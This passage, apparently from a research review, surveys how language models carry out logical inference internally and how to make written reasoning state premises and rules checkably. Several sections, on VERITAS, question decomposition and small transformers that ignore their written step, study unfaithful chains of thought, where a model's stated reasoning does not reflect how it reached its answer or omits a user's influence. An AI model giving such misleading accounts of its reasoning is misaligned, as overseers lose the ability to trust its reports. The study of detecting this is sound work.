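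The 13 heads are enough to make the answer depend on the question, but they may not be enough to solve the problem by themselves, because the frozen heads had processed a prompt with the same rules and facts, and the MLPs were never frozen.

The study's "rules" are conditional premises, like the clause about children under 21 in Omar's policy. The four groups of heads show that a model can retrieve conditional premises and simple facts separately. They do not include a component for modus ponens, or for inferring that an "or" statement is true because one of its alternatives is. The traced computation ends when the model chooses "A", which is itself a premise, and the model writes its conclusion about C only later.

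Hong and colleagues also tested Gemma-2-27B on rules with "and". This model has additional heads that attend to the words "and" and "or", and these heads strongly affect the answer when one word replaces the other. They come closer to an inference rule, because the choice of word determines which facts are enough to establish C. But they still respond to a word in a premise, and the researchers did not identify the step that applies the word's meaning.

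Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B reuse their rule-locating and decision heads when they later write "A or B implies C" in the proof. A premise in the text can therefore come from the same kind of search that the model used to choose its first word. This is weak evidence that the written proof reflects the model's reasoning, and it applies only to which premises the proof states.

### Small models trained on the task

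A network can solve these problems without keeping the steps separate. Hong and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on a longer version of the task, and one with only three layers reached 100% accuracy. Its first two layers already combine the facts with the word "and" or "or". A probe on the second layer always predicted a true variable for an "or" rule and a false one for an "and" rule. The third layer uses this partial answer and the letters in the rule to select the right variable.

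The less accurate pretrained models thus kept rules and premises more separate. Accuracy is poor evidence of separation, since a model that solves every problem may still mix the two.

Training a model to write out its steps can make its computation easier to separate into parts. In *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2025, since updated) trained a two-layer model to decide whether one implication follows from five others. For example, A → E follows from a shuffled list containing A → B, B → C, C → D and D → E. The model learned to copy out the implications in order and then write 1 for "yes". The researchers found separate circuits for completing an implication, moving on to the next one, and making the final decision.

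Most of this is copying by *induction heads*. If the text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head finds the earlier "A" and copies the "B" that followed it. The circuit contains the pattern for combining the conditional premises, which are in the text. Without written steps, Maltoni and Ferrara's models usually memorised their training examples or exploited biases in the data. The two-layer model comes close to separating inference rules from premises, but it was a tiny network that had learned nothing else. Maltoni and Ferrara point out that a large pretrained model may use a different mechanism from the one a small network learns.

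### More kinds of logical formula

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to 11 kinds of logical law and to four models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families. In one problem, A is true, B is false, and C is defined as "not A or not B". The model must immediately answer whether C is true. Some problems need one step and others two. The study broadens the range of logic more than the range of reasoning, because working out the truth value of a formula is a different task from drawing a conclusion from a conditional premise.

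At each layer, the researchers replaced the activations for one part of the prompt at a time with an average. Replacing the facts did the most damage in the early layers, replacing the formula in the middle layers, and replacing the question in the late layers. The order stayed the same when the formula came before the facts, so it does not depend only on the layout of the prompt. This is consistent with the earlier finding that fact-processing heads work late, because a model has to encode a fact before a later head can retrieve it.

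In the middle layers, models copy truth values from the facts to the letters in the formula. But the original facts often continue to affect the answer in the late layers, especially in two-step problems and with logical laws that are harder for the model. Chen and colleagues call this *fact retrospection*. It changes one part of the earlier picture, because the model returns to its premises while it works out the answer rather than finishing with them before it applies the logic.

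They also sorted attention heads into three roles: marking the boundaries between parts of the prompt, gathering information within a part, and retrieving truth values. When they disabled 64 fact-retrieving heads in Qwen3-14B, the model's probability for the correct answer minus its probability for the wrong one fell by 0.74. Disabling 64 heads without a role raised it by 0.04. In Llama, the three roles were hard to tell apart, and in Mistral, disabling heads without a role also did serious damage.

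None of the three roles corresponds to a particular logical law. The researchers can tell when the MLPs matter but not what they compute, and suggest that they might perform the logical operations. So the inference itself could happen in a part of the network that nobody has yet explained. The analysis also doesn't show how inference goes wrong, because it includes only problems that a model solved in both of their two versions. These were about 75% of the problems for Qwen3 but 35% to 40% for Llama and Mistral.

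### Completing a syllogism by suppressing a word

When researchers have traced an inference in more detail, the mechanism has not looked much like a logic textbook. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, gave GPT-2 Medium, an early model with 345 million parameters, syllogisms to complete:

> All A are B.
> All B are C.
> Therefore, all A are

The correct continuation is "C". According to the researchers, the model reaches it in four stages:

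1. Some heads recognise the repeated words "A are" and favour "B", which followed them in the first premise.
2. Induction heads detect that "B" occurs in both premises.
3. A head in layer 11 suppresses "B".
4. Further heads copy "C" to the end of the text, and "C" overtakes "B".

The model first repeats a premise and then corrects itself. Kim and colleagues note that an expert would instead apply a rule of inference systematically. If the model then explained that "is a kind of" is transitive, that would justify the answer but not describe how the model reached it.

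The circuit still worked when the researchers replaced the letters with numbers or wrote "Each ... is" instead of using "all". They also tested it on 15 valid forms of syllogism, including ones with "some" and "no". It was necessary and sufficient for the four forms on which the model was at least 60% accurate. The model did badly on the other 11, with only 4% accuracy on one of them.

This transfer may not reflect a general rule of logic. In every syllogism, the middle term appears in both premises and never in the conclusion, so suppressing the repeated term would help the model choose between "B" and "C" in many forms, regardless of why each form is valid. The same strategy might favour "C" after "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are", where "C" does not follow. Kim and colleagues tested only valid forms, so their results do not show whether the circuit can tell a valid argument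 from an invalid one.

Background knowledge also interferes. With ordinary words, the circuit was still necessary, but sufficient only when the premises were true, as in "All men are humans. All humans are mortal." With premises such as "All people are blond", the circuit alone could not restore the model's normal performance. The researchers then replaced the subject of the syllogism, such as "men", which should not affect the choice between the other two terms. When the terms were letters, the model's average preference for the correct term hardly changed. When they were words, it fell by 0.66, about three times its original value, although the effect varied greatly between examples. Kim and colleagues conclude that additional heads that encode world knowledge contaminate the circuit. This may be a source of the content effects described earlier.

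Pythia and Llama models with 0.4 to 1 billion parameters had similar circuits, while Qwen models suppressed the middle term at a different point in the text. A version of GPT-2 Medium trained with the critical-thinking method of Betz and colleagues had almost the same internal patterns as the original, so practice with explicit argument patterns apparently did not replace the suppression mechanism with a more conventional one.

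### A subspace for judging arguments

Instead of following individual heads, Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, looked for the smallest part of the residual stream that a model needs to judge an argument. They used Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B with extended reasoning switched off. The arguments combined a conditional premise with one fact, in four forms. Here they are with the premise "If the desk is cool, then it is pink":

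| Form | Fact | Conclusion | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | The desk is cool. | It is pink. | Yes |
| Denying the antecedent | The desk is not cool. | It is not pink. | No |
| Affirming the consequent | The desk is pink. | It is cool. | No |
| Modus tollens | The desk is not pink. | It is not cool. | Yes |

The full set had 10,720 arguments, half with ordinary words and half with invented ones. It also included versions with negated conclusions and 14 ways of phrasing the conditional premise, such as "All trains are clean" or a statement that one set is a subset of another. The model answered "1" for valid and "2" for invalid.

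At a chosen layer, the researchers replaced each token's activation h with

h′ = μ + UUᵀ(h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation on unrelated text, and the columns of U are k directions at right angles to each other. The formula keeps h's difference from the average along those k directions and discards the rest. If k is 1 and the single direction is u, it becomes μ + [u · (h − μ)]u, so only one number can vary from token to token. To remove the subspace, the researchers replaced UUᵀ with I − UUᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. This discards the difference along the k directions and keeps the rest.

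They trained U to reproduce the model's original answer probabilities, without using the correct answers. A model needed many directions in the early layers to keep judging arguments normally, but very few in later layers. One direction out of 3,840 was enough at layer 21 of Gemma, and two out of 4,096 were enough at layer 22 of Qwen.

The table shows accuracy with these subspaces kept or removed. The first row covers new subject matter, new phrasings and invented words, averaged over the two models.

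| Task | Unmodified model | Subspace removed | Only the subspace kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging arguments | 97–99% | 50–51% | 96–99% |
| Factual questions | 80–85% | Almost unchanged | At or below chance |
| Recalling words from a list | 100% | Almost unchanged | At or below chance |
| One-digit multiplication | Near 100% | Almost unchanged | At or below chance |

Removing the subspace also barely changed the models' predictions of ordinary text, while keeping only the subspace badly disrupted them. So by this layer, the models kept something specific to judging these arguments separate from their factual knowledge, memory and arithmetic.

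The wide range of phrasings makes this more impressive. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) had found that three smaller models, fine-tuned on the RuleTaker data, processed "if ... then" and "all" sentences very differently, though both express conditional premises. Kean and Boix-Adsera's subspaces worked for both, so their models may have reduced different wordings to a common form by the middle layers.

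Kean and Boix-Adsera say their results suggest a "core machinery for logic" similar to a network in the human brain. But the results were less clear on PrOntoQA, Saparov and He's dataset, where a question can take up to three steps. Removing the subspace affected performance, and so did keeping only the subspace. The subspace may contribute to longer deductions, but it does not contain everything the model needs for them.

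### An inference rule or only a verdict

The experiment does not show whether the subspace contains the inference rule, a label for the argument's form, or only the verdict "valid" or "invalid".

A verdict on the argument's validity would by itself explain most of the results. If Gemma has already judged the argument by layer 21 and stores the outcome as a single number, keeping that number would preserve the answer, and removing it would leave the model guessing. The fact and multiplication tasks don't need the verdict, so removing it wouldn't affect them. U was also likely to capture just a verdict, because its training only required it to preserve the choice between "1" and "2". The chosen layers are also close to where probes could first read an argument's validity from the activations, and in Qwen's two-dimensional subspace, a straight line separates valid arguments from invalid ones.

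At layer 22, Qwen's logic subspace must have contained something more specific to logic than a choice between digits, because removing it barely affected factual questions with the answer labels "1" and "2". In the last tested layer, removing the subspace ruined performance on those questions but not on the same questions with the labels "A" and "B", so by then it had come to carry the answer when the labels were digits.

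Gemma's activations provide some evidence that it represents more than whether an argument is valid. When the researchers plotted the activations in a two-dimensional version of the subspace, the arguments clustered by their four forms. If the subspace encoded only validity, modus ponens and modus tollens would share a position, since both are valid. But a label for an argument's form is not the rule that leads from its premises to its conclusion. A model could classify an argument as modus tollens and retrieve the fact that this form is valid, much as the syllogism systems at SemEval looked up forms in a table.

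A further test would be to ask the model to write the conclusion itself, then patch the subspace from a modus ponens argument into a modus tollens argument. The patch should change little if the subspace encodes only the verdict on validity, since both arguments are valid, but it should change the conclusion if the subspace helps determine which conclusion follows. Kean and Boix-Adsera report no such experiment. They also did not compare their subspace with the overlapping directions for validity and plausibility that Bertolazzi and colleagues found, so it could encode a general approval signal that happens to affect this task.

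### A subspace shared by two kinds of proof

Fang, Thai and Lei (2026), in *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace*, use almost the same name for something quite different. They ran models on pairs of proofs, one in English and one in symbols. One example pairs "Every bird can fly" with ∀x (bird(x) → can_fly(x)). They found 32 directions along which the activations for the two versions varied together, then strengthened those directions while the model wrote a chain of thought.

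Accuracy rose by 1.6 to 11 percentage points across five models and four benchmarks. Steering in random directions brought no consistent gain. Directions learned on PrOntoQA also helped a little on exam-style questions, which suggests they capture something more general than the invented categories in the training proofs.

Yet this subspace does not separate logic from content. Names and concepts appeared in it most strongly, and words such as "all" and "not" more weakly. This follows from the method, since an English proof and its translation share subject matter as well as logical structure. Some directions responded mainly to names and others mainly to logical words, so there may be a finer division within the subspace.

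Steering also changed the written chains. Llama-3.1-8B used "so" 18.3% more often, "since" 7.0% more often, and verbs such as "think" and "assume" less often. Chains that had been wrong without steering became almost ten steps shorter on average. More connectives make premises and conclusions easier to mark, but Fang and colleagues judged the reasoning mainly by its final answers, so their results do not show whether the inferences improved.

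### Representations that a model can put into words

Another line of research looks for internal information that a model is disposed to express. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed the *Jacobian lens*, which translates the activations at any layer into words. It first measures how small changes at that layer would affect the final layer, averaged over many ordinary texts. This gives a matrix J. For an activation h, the lens is

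lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

The model normally uses the matrix W to turn its final activations into scores for each word. The function norm rescales the activations, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Each word in the vocabulary then has its own direction at each layer, and these directions together form what the researchers call the *J-space*.

According to Kean and Boix-Adsera's summary, the model uses a sparse set of these representations for flexible inference and explicit reports, but can parse text and make routine inferences without that set. If routine inference includes steps such as applying modus ponens to a familiar premise, a model could take such a step without representing it in a form it can readily put into words. Its written account of the step would then have to come from a source other than such a representation.

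The summary leaves unclear whether this space contains inferential operations or only the content they act on. The lens alone would have difficulty distinguishing the two, because it produces words. If a model is about to conclude that Fae is a mammal, the lens might produce "mammal", which is content. If it produced "therefore", that would show only that the model was inclined to use the word, not which rule it was applying, since many rules lead to a "therefore". Kean and Boix-Adsera propose comparing their logic subspace with the J-space to test whether judging these arguments depends on the J-space.

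### Detecting unfaithful chains from activations

In October 2026, Wang, He and colleagues applied the lens to written reasoning in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*. They built VERITAS, a system that classifies a whole chain as faithful or unfaithful. It starts from pairs of chains that answer the same question, one labelled faithful and the other unfaithful. For each layer and each fifth of the chain, it computes the average difference between the two chains' activations, then finds the words whose directions best match that difference. For a new chain, VERITAS records which of those words' directions are active, where they are active and how the pattern changes. A simple classifier then uses this information to label the chain.

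The researchers tested VERITAS on five datasets with activations from two models. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on faithful and unfaithful chains, so guessing scores 50%. VERITAS averaged 74.9% with Qwen3-4B and 73.7% with Llama-3.1-8B. The best of the other methods averaged 65.5% and 64.4%. VERITAS did best on BonaFide, a set of chains that follow a misleading hint (85.2% and 88.4%), and worst on difficult biomedical questions (64.1% and 62.1%). An ordinary probe on Qwen's activations did nearly as well on BonaFide, at 81.9%.

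VERITAS mostly measured activations in models that had not written the chains. Ten models wrote the BonaFide chains, and four wrote those in the other datasets. Wang and colleagues fed each finished chain to Qwen or Llama and recorded the activations as that model processed the text. These figures therefore mostly reflect how one model represents another model's reasoning, not how the original model reached its answer.

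The labels raise a related problem because BonaFide counts a chain that follows the hint as faithful if it acknowledges relying on the hint. A classifier could detect that acknowledgment in the text without any information about the original computation. The words that best distinguished faithful chains, including "text", "provided" and "statement", are consistent with this explanation. The system did far better than language models that read the same chains, but those models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a stronger one might close much of the gap.

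VERITAS may still be useful for finding chains to inspect more closely. A classifier trained on one of the four FaithCoT-Bench datasets kept about 90% of its accuracy on the others. But it classifies the chain as a whole and does not identify an omitted premise or a misreported rule. A better test of whether activations reveal unfaithfulness would use activations recorded from the original model as it wrote the chain.

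### From single answers to long chains

The most detailed evidence comes from one-word answers to short problems. Hong and colleagues analysed the first word of a proof, Kim and colleagues the last word of a syllogism, and Kean and Boix-Adsera a single digit. The largest model in these studies has 27 billion parameters. Fang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues studied longer written reasoning in pretrained models, but averaged activations over whole proofs or fifths of a reasoning chain and did not trace individual inferences.

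A long chain may work differently, because each conclusion the model writes becomes text that it can retrieve later. When the model reaches line 4 of Omar's example, it could take "Maya is under 21" from line 2 or compare 19 with 21 again. Both would produce the same sentence, but the model would actually use line 2 as a premise only in the first case. Kean and Boix-Adsera suggest testing whether successive steps use the same subspace. They left this test out because long chains would require much more computing power. Nobody has yet traced a long chain closely enough to say which premises and inference rules the model used at each step.

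## How to get a model to write its premises and rules separately

The simplest way is to ask. A user can tell the model to list the facts it starts from, then the general statements it relies on, and then each step with the claims it uses and the rule it applies. For Omar's question, the answer might be:

> Facts: (F1) Omar holds the policy. (F2) Maya is his daughter. (F3) Maya is 19.  
> General statements: (G1) The holder's children under 21 qualify for cover. (G2) A daughter is a child of her parent.  
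> Steps: (S1) Maya is under 21, from F3 by comparing numbers. (S2) Maya is Omar's child, from F2 and G2 by generalized modus ponens. (S3) Maya qualifies for cover, from F1, G1, S1 and S2 by generalized modus ponens.

Unlike the original four lines, this version states the premise about daughters and names every rule. But a prompt can't force the model to follow the layout or stop it from choosing S3 first and then writing the rest to fit. Stricter methods limit what the model can read at each step, use a program to make the inferences, or train the model by rewarding steps that pass a check.

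### Prompts and separate calls

McGinness and Baumgartner (2025), in *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, gave leading models from 2023 to 2025 explicit strategies for PrOntoQA problems. One prompt told the model to reason from the facts to the answer, another to reason from the question back to the facts, and a third to work backwards to find the relevant statements and then forwards to the answer. They called a response faithful if it contained every required fact and conditional premise in the order the strategy prescribed, so "faithful" here means only that the model followed its instructions.

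Specific instructions and examples raised the accuracy of the 2023 models but made much less difference to most of the later ones, which usually reasoned step by step without being told to. Even on these simple problems, the chains of reasoning were hard to parse automatically. McGinness and Baumgartner wrote 118 text patterns to find the facts and conditional premises, and still had to review 835 responses by hand.

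A prompt also leaves the whole problem available to the model at every step. *Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) avoids this by splitting each step between two calls to a model. The first call selects statements from the problem, and the second draws a conclusion from those statements alone. The conclusion is added to the available statements, and the cycle repeats. On ten logic tasks, a model with 7 billion parameters did more than twice as well with this method as without it.

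In the version that *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022) describes, the first call can only pick statements already in the list, so it can't invent a premise. To reach S2 in Omar's case, it would pass F2 and G2 to the second call, which would receive nothing else. A remark by Omar that he was sure Maya qualified could not affect that inference directly, but it could affect which statements the first call selects, because that call receives the question. The second call can still draw on background knowledge from training, and it doesn't have to name a rule.

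### Translation for a solver

A program can also do the inference instead of the model. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) had a model translate each question into a mixture of English comments and code, which a separate program then ran to get the answer. For a question about three parked cars and two more arriving, the comments split the problem into smaller questions, list the dependencies between them, and quote the supporting text, while the code adds the numbers.

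Lyu and colleagues had OpenAI's Codex translate each question into code, then ran the code to get the answer. Compared with an ordinary chain of thought, this raised accuracy from 63.3% to 72.3% on school mathematics problems and from 48.5% to 58.9% on questions about family relationships. It lowered accuracy from 72.5% to 63.0% on StrategyQA, whose questions depend more on general knowledge. When they had the model work out the answer itself instead of running the code, accuracy on the mathematics problems dropped by 50.8 points.

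A later system, in *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (2025), shows what such a translation looks like for a problem in the style of PrOntoQA:

| English | Translation | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Stella is a dumpus. | dumpus(Stella, True) | Fact |
| Every dumpus is not red. | dumpus($x, True) >> red($x, False) | Conditional premise |
| Stella is not red. | red(Stella, False) | Statement to test |

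As in VeriCoT, the model writes the premises and the solver holds the inference rules, but here the solver also produces the answer. The separation is less complete in the family questions, where Lyu and colleagues' solver stores conditional premises about families, such as "the son of one's daughter is one's grandson", where the inference rules would be.

*Logic-LM* (2023), which describes a similar method, guarantees faithful reasoning "as long as the problem formulation is correct". But even if the translation is wrong, the derivation is an exact record of how the solver got from its premises to the answer. The derivation doesn't show how the model chose the translation, and Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that this stage remains opaque. If Omar's confidence about Leo led the model to write the age limit as 25, the code would not show that influence.

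False premises can also lead to correct answers. Asked whether Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, the model correctly answered "True", but its chain included the false claim that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India. When human readers rated StrategyQA chains with correct answers, only 66.7% of the ratings were "completely correct", compared with over 90% for mathematics, although some of the readers' complaints were mistaken. The English comments are another weak point, because nothing in the main experiments forces them to match the code. Removing them barely changed accuracy on three of the four datasets Lyu and colleagues tested.

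Small models can now do this translation. McGinness and Baumgartner had models with at most 15 billion parameters write PrOntoQA problems as facts, conditional premises and a query for the solver Z3. Accuracy was close to perfect, with about a fifth of the computation DeepSeek-R1 used. To catch mistakes, they ran each program once with the query and once with its negation. If both runs gave the same result, the translation had to be wrong, and the model tried again. This test would miss the age limit of 25, since the two runs of that translation give different results. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) also has a model write a restricted program for a solver, and adds a way to relax the constraints because translation errors persist.

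### Training a model to write checkable proofs

With a solver pipeline, the model never makes the inferences. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, trained models to make them and to label them. In their method, PROOF-R1, the model receives every premise both in English and as a formula, so it has nothing to translate. It first writes a free-form analysis and then a list of proof steps. Each step is a triple:

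step = (D, c, ρ)

Here D lists the premises and earlier steps that the step depends on, c is its conclusion, and ρ names an inference rule. The model chooses ρ from eight rules of logic, including modus tollens and disjunctive syllogism, plus a label for the final answer.

A program puts each step through four checks:

1. *Format.* The step must have all its parts in the right form.
2. *Entailment.* A solver takes the formulas in D and adds the negation of c. If they can't all be true together, D entails c. A step may cite only original premises and conclusions that have already passed.
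3. *Rule.* The named rule must lead from D to c.
4. *Progress.* The conclusion must not repeat an earlier one, restate a premise or be true whatever the premises are.

A badly formatted step scores 0. A correctly formatted step scores 0.1 if its conclusion doesn't follow, 0.3 if the conclusion follows but the step fails the rule or progress check, and 1 if it passes every check.

One problem about a man called Jayceon shows the difference. One premise is that he does not have raw talent. Another is that he either has raw talent or is dedicated, but not both. With T for talent, D for dedication and ⊕ for "one or the other but not both", the solver tests whether these three formulas can be true together:

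¬T, T ⊕ D, ¬D

They can't, because the first and third make both halves of the second false. So the premises entail that Jayceon is dedicated. This inference uses exclusive disjunction *elimination*, which derives B from A ⊕ B and ¬A. Exclusive disjunction *introduction* instead derives A ⊕ B from A and ¬B.

| Conclusion | Named rule | Result of the checks | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayceon is not dedicated. | Introduction | Does not follow | 0.1 |
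| Jayceon is dedicated. | Introduction | Follows, but the rule is wrong | 0.3 |
| Jayceon is dedicated. | Elimination | Passes | 1 |

Qwen2.5-7B wrote the first version before training and the third after it. The second is a made-up variant in which the inference is sound and only the label is wrong.

During training, Zhang and colleagues compare each step's reward with a running average for steps that name the same rule, and they keep this average between 0.3 and 0.7. As a result, a sound step with the wrong label never gets positive credit from the checks. A step also gets credit or blame for the final answer, but only if the links in D show that the answer depends on it.

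A step can pass the rule check even if it uses more than the named rule. In the next step of the Jayceon proof, the trained model combines three statements: he is dedicated, he achieves success, and if he is dedicated, then he either achieves success or stays humble, but not both. It concludes that he does not stay humble and names exclusive disjunction elimination as the rule. The step also needs modus ponens to get the either-or statement from the conditional premise. The instructions require the model to name the elimination rule in such cases, and the check accepts the step because it only requires that D entail what the named rule needs.

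### What the training changed

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on ProverQA, a set of logic problems generated with a theorem prover. The model was 3.2 percentage points more accurate than with the best alternative method. Training raised the share of its steps that passed the entailment check from 67.6% to 70.2%, and the share that passed the rule check from 18.9% to 41.2%. Replacing Z3 with any of three other logic-checking programs did not change these rates.

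Rewarding only correct answers and a valid format had the opposite effect on the labels. With this reward, Qwen2.5-7B passed the entailment check on 68.1% of steps but the rule check on only 12.5%. The stronger Qwen3-8B passed the rule check on 82.2% of steps with the same reward and 94.4% with PROOF-R1. So a capable model can often name its rules without being rewarded for it, but a weaker one may get worse at naming them while its answers improve.

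To test transfer, Zhang and colleagues tried the ProverQA-trained models on problems from ProofWriter and from FOLIO, a set written by people. The table shows results before and after training, in per cent.

| Model and test | Accuracy | Steps entailed | Steps with an accepted rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ProverQA | 46.3 → 54.0 | 50.1 → 54.7 | 9.2 → 23.0 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, ProverQA | 71.8 → 89.3 | 82.6 → 95.0 | 52.5 → 87.3 |
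| Qwen3-8B, FOLIO | 88.9 → 90.9 | 64.5 → 82.6 | 38.9 → 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, ProofWriter | 80.9 → 94.9 | 77.1 → 97.6 | 51.8 → 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FOLIO | 49.7 → 62.8 | 69.0 → 69.3 | 15.0 → 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ProofWriter | 48.7 → 67.3 | 66.4 → 73.0 | 15.6 → 31.3 |

The FOLIO test used only 51 problems with three answers each, so Qwen3-8B's gain in accuracy amounts to three answers. The gain in labelling is more convincing because it extends to seven kinds of rule that were absent from training, such as reasoning from "some" statements. On steps that named one of these rules, the share with an accepted rule rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. However, the prompt listed and explained the new rules, so the model only had to apply the unfamiliar names, not think of them.

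These rates are for single steps, so a proof of several steps from Llama or Qwen2.5 will usually contain at least one label that the program rejects. The problems also avoid the main difficulty in ordinary reasoning, because each question supplies all the premises needed, already in formal notation.

### Rewards for new conclusions

SPRING, the method that Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026) present in *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, also uses a solver during training, but does not check rule names. The model writes the problem's clues as formulas, then alternates between an English explanation and a formal conclusion, and finally gives its answer. A step counts as novel if it follows from the clues but not from the earlier steps alone, and if it does not just restate a clue. When the clues as written can all be true together, the model earns an additional reward for its reasoning:

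0.40 × novelty + 0.30 × consistency with the answer − 0.15 × contradictions

This amount counts in full if the final answer is right and by half if it is completely wrong.

On ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles about matching people to attributes, Qwen3-8B solved 77.9% with this reward. It solved 70.9% when Ali and colleagues kept the same layout but rewarded only correct answers and parsable output. With the full reward minus its novelty term, it solved 69.4%. On the puzzles it solved, the smaller Qwen3-4B averaged 22 steps with the full reward and 35 without the novelty term.

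A SPRING chain puts its clues in one block and its conclusions in another, but it does not record which clues or which rule support each conclusion. The solver checks only that the conclusion follows from the whole set of clues, so the reader has to find the relevant premises and the rule. PROOF-R1 records both. It also receives correct formulas for its premises, whereas SPRING's solver works from the model's own version of the clues. If the model misreads a clue, the solver will accept steps that follow from the misreading. This may be why 99% of the readable steps in Qwen3-4B's failed attempts were valid, though those attempts could also have failed because the model stopped before solving the puzzle.

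### When a small model uses the step it writes

All these methods get a model to write steps in a set form. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied when a model also uses what it has written. They trained transformers with three layers from scratch on two million short calculations such as

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The numbers run from 0 to 96 and wrap around, so −1 becomes 96. The first expression is the prompt, the second is a written reasoning step, and the last number is the answer. After training, a model could compute the answer from the written step, which takes one operation, or from the prompt, which takes two. To test which it did, the researchers replaced the 18 with a random number and checked whether the answer changed.

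They also added two kinds of noise to the training data. Prompt noise replaced one of the first two numbers in the prompt with a random one in some examples. Reasoning noise did the same to the first number of the written step. When the reasoning noise was low, the models used the written step. Above a critical level, they quickly switched to ignoring it. This threshold depends on the amount of prompt noise, so it has no single value, but three of the combinations show the pattern:

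| Prompt noise | Reasoning noise | Basis of the answer after training |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | The written step |
| 10% | 10% | Both, with near-random guesses when they disagreed |
| 1% | 10% | The prompt |

In the last case, a model that relies on the written step can be right only about 90% of the time, while one that recalculates from the prompt can reach 99%. The model first learned to use the written step, which was easier, and was about 90% accurate. With more training, it switched to recalculating from the prompt. Its accuracy rose to about 99%, but its written step no longer affected its answer. When Wang and colleagues made the calculation from the prompt harder, it took more noise to make the models switch. Models trained without noise also used the written step, although recalculating from the prompt would have been just as accurate.

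All of these models learned the format, usually within the first thousand training steps. Whether a model then used the written step to produce its answer depended on how reliable and easy that route was, not on the format. The result comes from tiny networks that had learned only arithmetic, and Wang and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning. The written step was also a premise for the last calculation, while the rule, subtraction, appeared only as a minus sign.

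### Whether a checkable format is also a faithful one

If a later step can use only conclusions that have been written down and accepted, an unstated premise has fewer ways to affect the answer. A solver pipeline fully meets this condition once the translation is finished, and separate calls partly meet it. PROOF-R1 does not meet it while the model is writing, because the program checks only the finished text. Until then, the model can read every premise, its free-form analysis and the steps that the program will later reject. Steps that cite a rejected conclusion lose their reward, but that conclusion may still have influenced them.

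Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested how much the restriction matters. They had an early Anthropic model break questions into smaller ones. For example, to decide whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the model wrote a question about when each band formed, answered 1996 and 2004, and compared the dates. In one version, the model wrote all the questions and answers in a single text. In the other, it answered each smaller question in a separate call that did not include the original question.

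| | Ordinary chain | Questions and answers in one text | Answers in separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

The new layout alone made the answer depend more on the written premises, but it also made the model more likely to follow a suggestion from the user that its reasoning never mentioned. Only the separate calls improved both measures. A call that asks when Paramore formed gives the model no reason to favour "yes" or "no". Some accuracy was still lost, probably because the calls that chose the small questions and combined the answers worked from the original question. This is good evidence that limiting what the model can read does more for faithfulness than the layout does, although it comes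 from one model that is now several generations old. The evidence doesn't cover named rules, since neither version asked for any.

There are three reasons to doubt that PROOF-R1's written proof produced its answer. First, the model writes a free-form analysis before the proof, so it may choose its answer before it writes the first triple, just as some models in the earlier experiments had an answer before they began a chain. Second, the step rewards apply only to the text of the triples. They can change the analysis indirectly, because the same network writes both, but they do not directly reward an analysis that matches the proof. Third, the rule comes last in each triple. The model writes that Jayceon is dedicated before it writes "exclusive disjunction elimination", so writing the rule's name cannot have helped it reach that conclusion.

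One of Zhang and colleagues' own comparisons also supports this. When they trained Qwen3-8B without rewards for the step checks, the share of steps with an accepted rule on the hardest problems was 57.7% instead of 90.2%. Accuracy was 90.3% instead of 92.6%. The model found nearly as many correct answers while naming far fewer rules correctly, so most of its answers did not depend on naming the rules correctly. This evidence is indirect, because a model might apply a rule properly and mislabel it.

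Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Ali and colleagues tested whether the written steps caused the answers. With PROOF-R1, a researcher could keep the premises, change an accepted conclusion to "Jayceon is not dedicated", and let the model finish, once with the free-form analysis and once without it. If the answer changed only when the analysis was missing, the model had been relying on the analysis and not on the proof. The researcher could then restore the conclusion and change only the name of the rule. The answer would probably stay the same, because the next step depends on the conclusion that Jayceon is dedicated and doesn't use the rule's name.
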